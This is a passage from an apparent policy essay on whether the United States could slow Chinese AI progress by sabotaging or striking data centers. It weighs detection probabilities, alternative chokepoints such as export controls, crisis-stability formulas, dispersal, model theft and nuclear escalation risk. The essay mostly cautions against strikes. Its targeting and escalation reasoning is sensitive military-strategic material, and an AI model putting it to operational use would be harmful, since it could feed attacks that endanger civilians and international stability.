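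The runs worth delaying may also be the easiest to find. A Chinese developer that wanted to match the largest American runs in raw compute would need at least hundreds of megawatts, and satellite searches work best on large sites. If only three campuses could host such a run, a 90% chance of finding each would give a 73% chance of finding them all. The main reason to doubt this argument is that Chinese developers have so far kept close to the frontier with much smaller runs. The argument would become stronger if progress came to depend more on the size of runs.

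China's total stock of AI compute is also small compared with America's. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. The 360,000 H100e that survived the example attack would be about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for a single American site, Colossus 2.

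That difference would matter a great deal in an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors. This is the activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, and the size of the fleet depends on how many chips it can run on. A country with a fifth of its former compute could still train a model on 16,000 chips, but it could run only about a fifth as many AI researchers. The 16,000-chip example therefore shows that China could keep training good models after an attack, not that it could still win a race. However, a fleet of AI researchers is easier to spread over small sites than a training run, which weakens this argument.

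A threat can also influence a defender even if the attacker can't be sure of complete success. In the ten-site example, the attacker has only a 35% chance of finding all ten, but the owner of any one site faces a 90% chance that the attacker has found it. A company deciding whether to put billions of dollars into a single campus cares about the 90% chance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which states restrain their own AI development to avoid provoking sabotage, so the attacker might never have to carry out the threat.

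Finally, data centers may not be the weakest point of China's AI effort:

- **Chip supply.** Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Export controls already do part of this without anyone knowing a Chinese address. They slow the growth of the stock but don't remove chips that have arrived.
- **Access abroad.** Rented chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for China, and the United States has started to restrict them by licensing.
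- **Staff.** A few hundred people can build a frontier model, and some might accept jobs in other countries. Their former colleagues would still know the methods.
- **Power.** A very large campus depends on a supply that few places can provide. But the same grid serves homes and hospitals, so interfering with it would harm many people who have nothing to do with AI.

Controls on chips and access are slow and incomplete, but they are reversible and far less likely than an attack to start a war. That makes them better suited to a government that is uncertain where the chips are.

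### How uncertainty affects a crisis

Uncertainty about success should usually make an attacker more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a state must stand to gain before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

Gain needed = (fixed cost + (1 − π) × damage from nuclear war) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If we ignore the fixed cost, the gain must be worth at least 11% of the damage from nuclear war when π is 90%, and at least 186% when π is 35%. So a fall in confidence from 90% to 35% raises the required gain about 17-fold.

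Unlike a disarming strike on nuclear forces, a perfect attack on data centers would leave the defender's nuclear weapons untouched, so the attacker would still risk retaliation. It would have to weigh that risk against an uncertain gain.

Other pressures push towards acting early. The same paper argues that an AI race is less stable than a nuclear standoff, because a state that waits while its rival wins could lose everything and have no means of striking back. Arnold describes a self-reinforcing fear in which each side expects to be attacked once it looks close to superintelligence, and so has a reason to attack first. Good intelligence can add to the pressure, since a list of sites goes out of date as companies move chips. An agency that believes its list is complete this month may not expect it to be complete next year.

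*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) looks at a similar problem in agreements to limit AI. It calculates how long the country that is behind has to answer a violation by subtracting the delay in putting a response into effect from the catch-up time. If catching up takes 12 months and a response takes four, the country has eight months to spare. If growth in compute cuts the 12 months to six, it has two. These numbers are illustrative, but the paper's main point is that more compute leaves less time to respond. A government with two months has little chance to check a doubtful report about a building. The paper assumes a response time for the leading country instead of deriving one, so it is less informative about an American decision to attack.

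An attacker who can't identify the important sites may attack too many. Suppose ten of the ministry's 52 large facilities do frontier training, and analysts correctly flag nine of them but also wrongly flag a fifth of the other 42. Their list would have about 17 sites, almost half of them mistakes. An attacker determined not to miss the tenth site would have to hit all 52, including 42 that did other work. Some of those would serve banks, hospitals or universities. The wider the attack, the harder it would be for China to believe it had a limited aim.

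*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the danger of miscalculation could be greatest in a crisis, when leaders have to make sense of large amounts of AI-generated data under time pressure.

Defenders can respond to the threat of attack by dispersing their AI infrastructure. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its own so that no one could expect a first strike to succeed, and that it formally promise not to attack Chinese AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours a more resilient AI industry as a way to deter conflict. Chinese planners could apply the same reasoning to their own infrastructure.

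Hendrycks and Khoja fear the opposite effect, arguing that a secretive and heavily protected race would invite panic and that some kinds of hardening could look like a drastic escalation. Both views are plausible, because a rival can't easily tell whether a developer has dispersed its chips to survive an attack or to prepare a secret project. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the defender offers another form of reassurance, such as inspections.

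Small experiments suggest that splitting a training run over eight sites takes about 1.5 times the compute, which would be a burden for China but not a prohibitive one. Public discussion of strikes gives Chinese companies one more reason to disperse. The Chinese news outlet 看看新闻 presented the CNAS proposal as a sign of American anxiety, and officials who plan data centers have presumably heard of it too. A threat that relies on China having large, visible campuses could therefore lead China to build fewer of them.

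### Copied models, other countries and nuclear weapons

Even a completely successful attack would not remove the models China already has. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy to other cities, and anyone can download many of the leading Chinese ones. Running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training it. Developers also save copies during training, so a company that lost a cluster halfway through a run could resume on other chips if it had stored a copy elsewhere.

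China might also steal models instead of training them. Delaney notes that a country that is behind can keep up by stealing the leader's model files if the leader fails to protect them. Hendrycks and Khoja think security at most AI companies is poor enough for capable states to get in. An attack on Chinese data centers wouldn't prevent such theft and would give China a stronger motive for it. Better security at American companies would be a safer way to protect the American lead.

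A plan that covered only China would also miss the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which could supply the 16,000-chip run many times over. Some of these chips are in Norway, a NATO ally, and Washington can restrict access to chips abroad without force. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers abroad may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

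The risk of nuclear war applies to every version of the plan that uses open force inside China. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons with which to respond. Stokes himself calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim may see an attack as more aggressive than the attacker intended.

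Supporters of MAIM want an agreed escalation ladder that begins with warnings and limited covert interference rather than strikes, which would leave time to negotiate. The lower steps carry less risk of war, but they are also less likely to have a lasting effect, and they depend just as much as strikes do on knowing which systems to target. If they failed, an American president would have to decide whether to go further without knowing how much of China's training capacity was still hidden. The president would also be relying on intelligence that China had strong reason to degrade after the first attempts.
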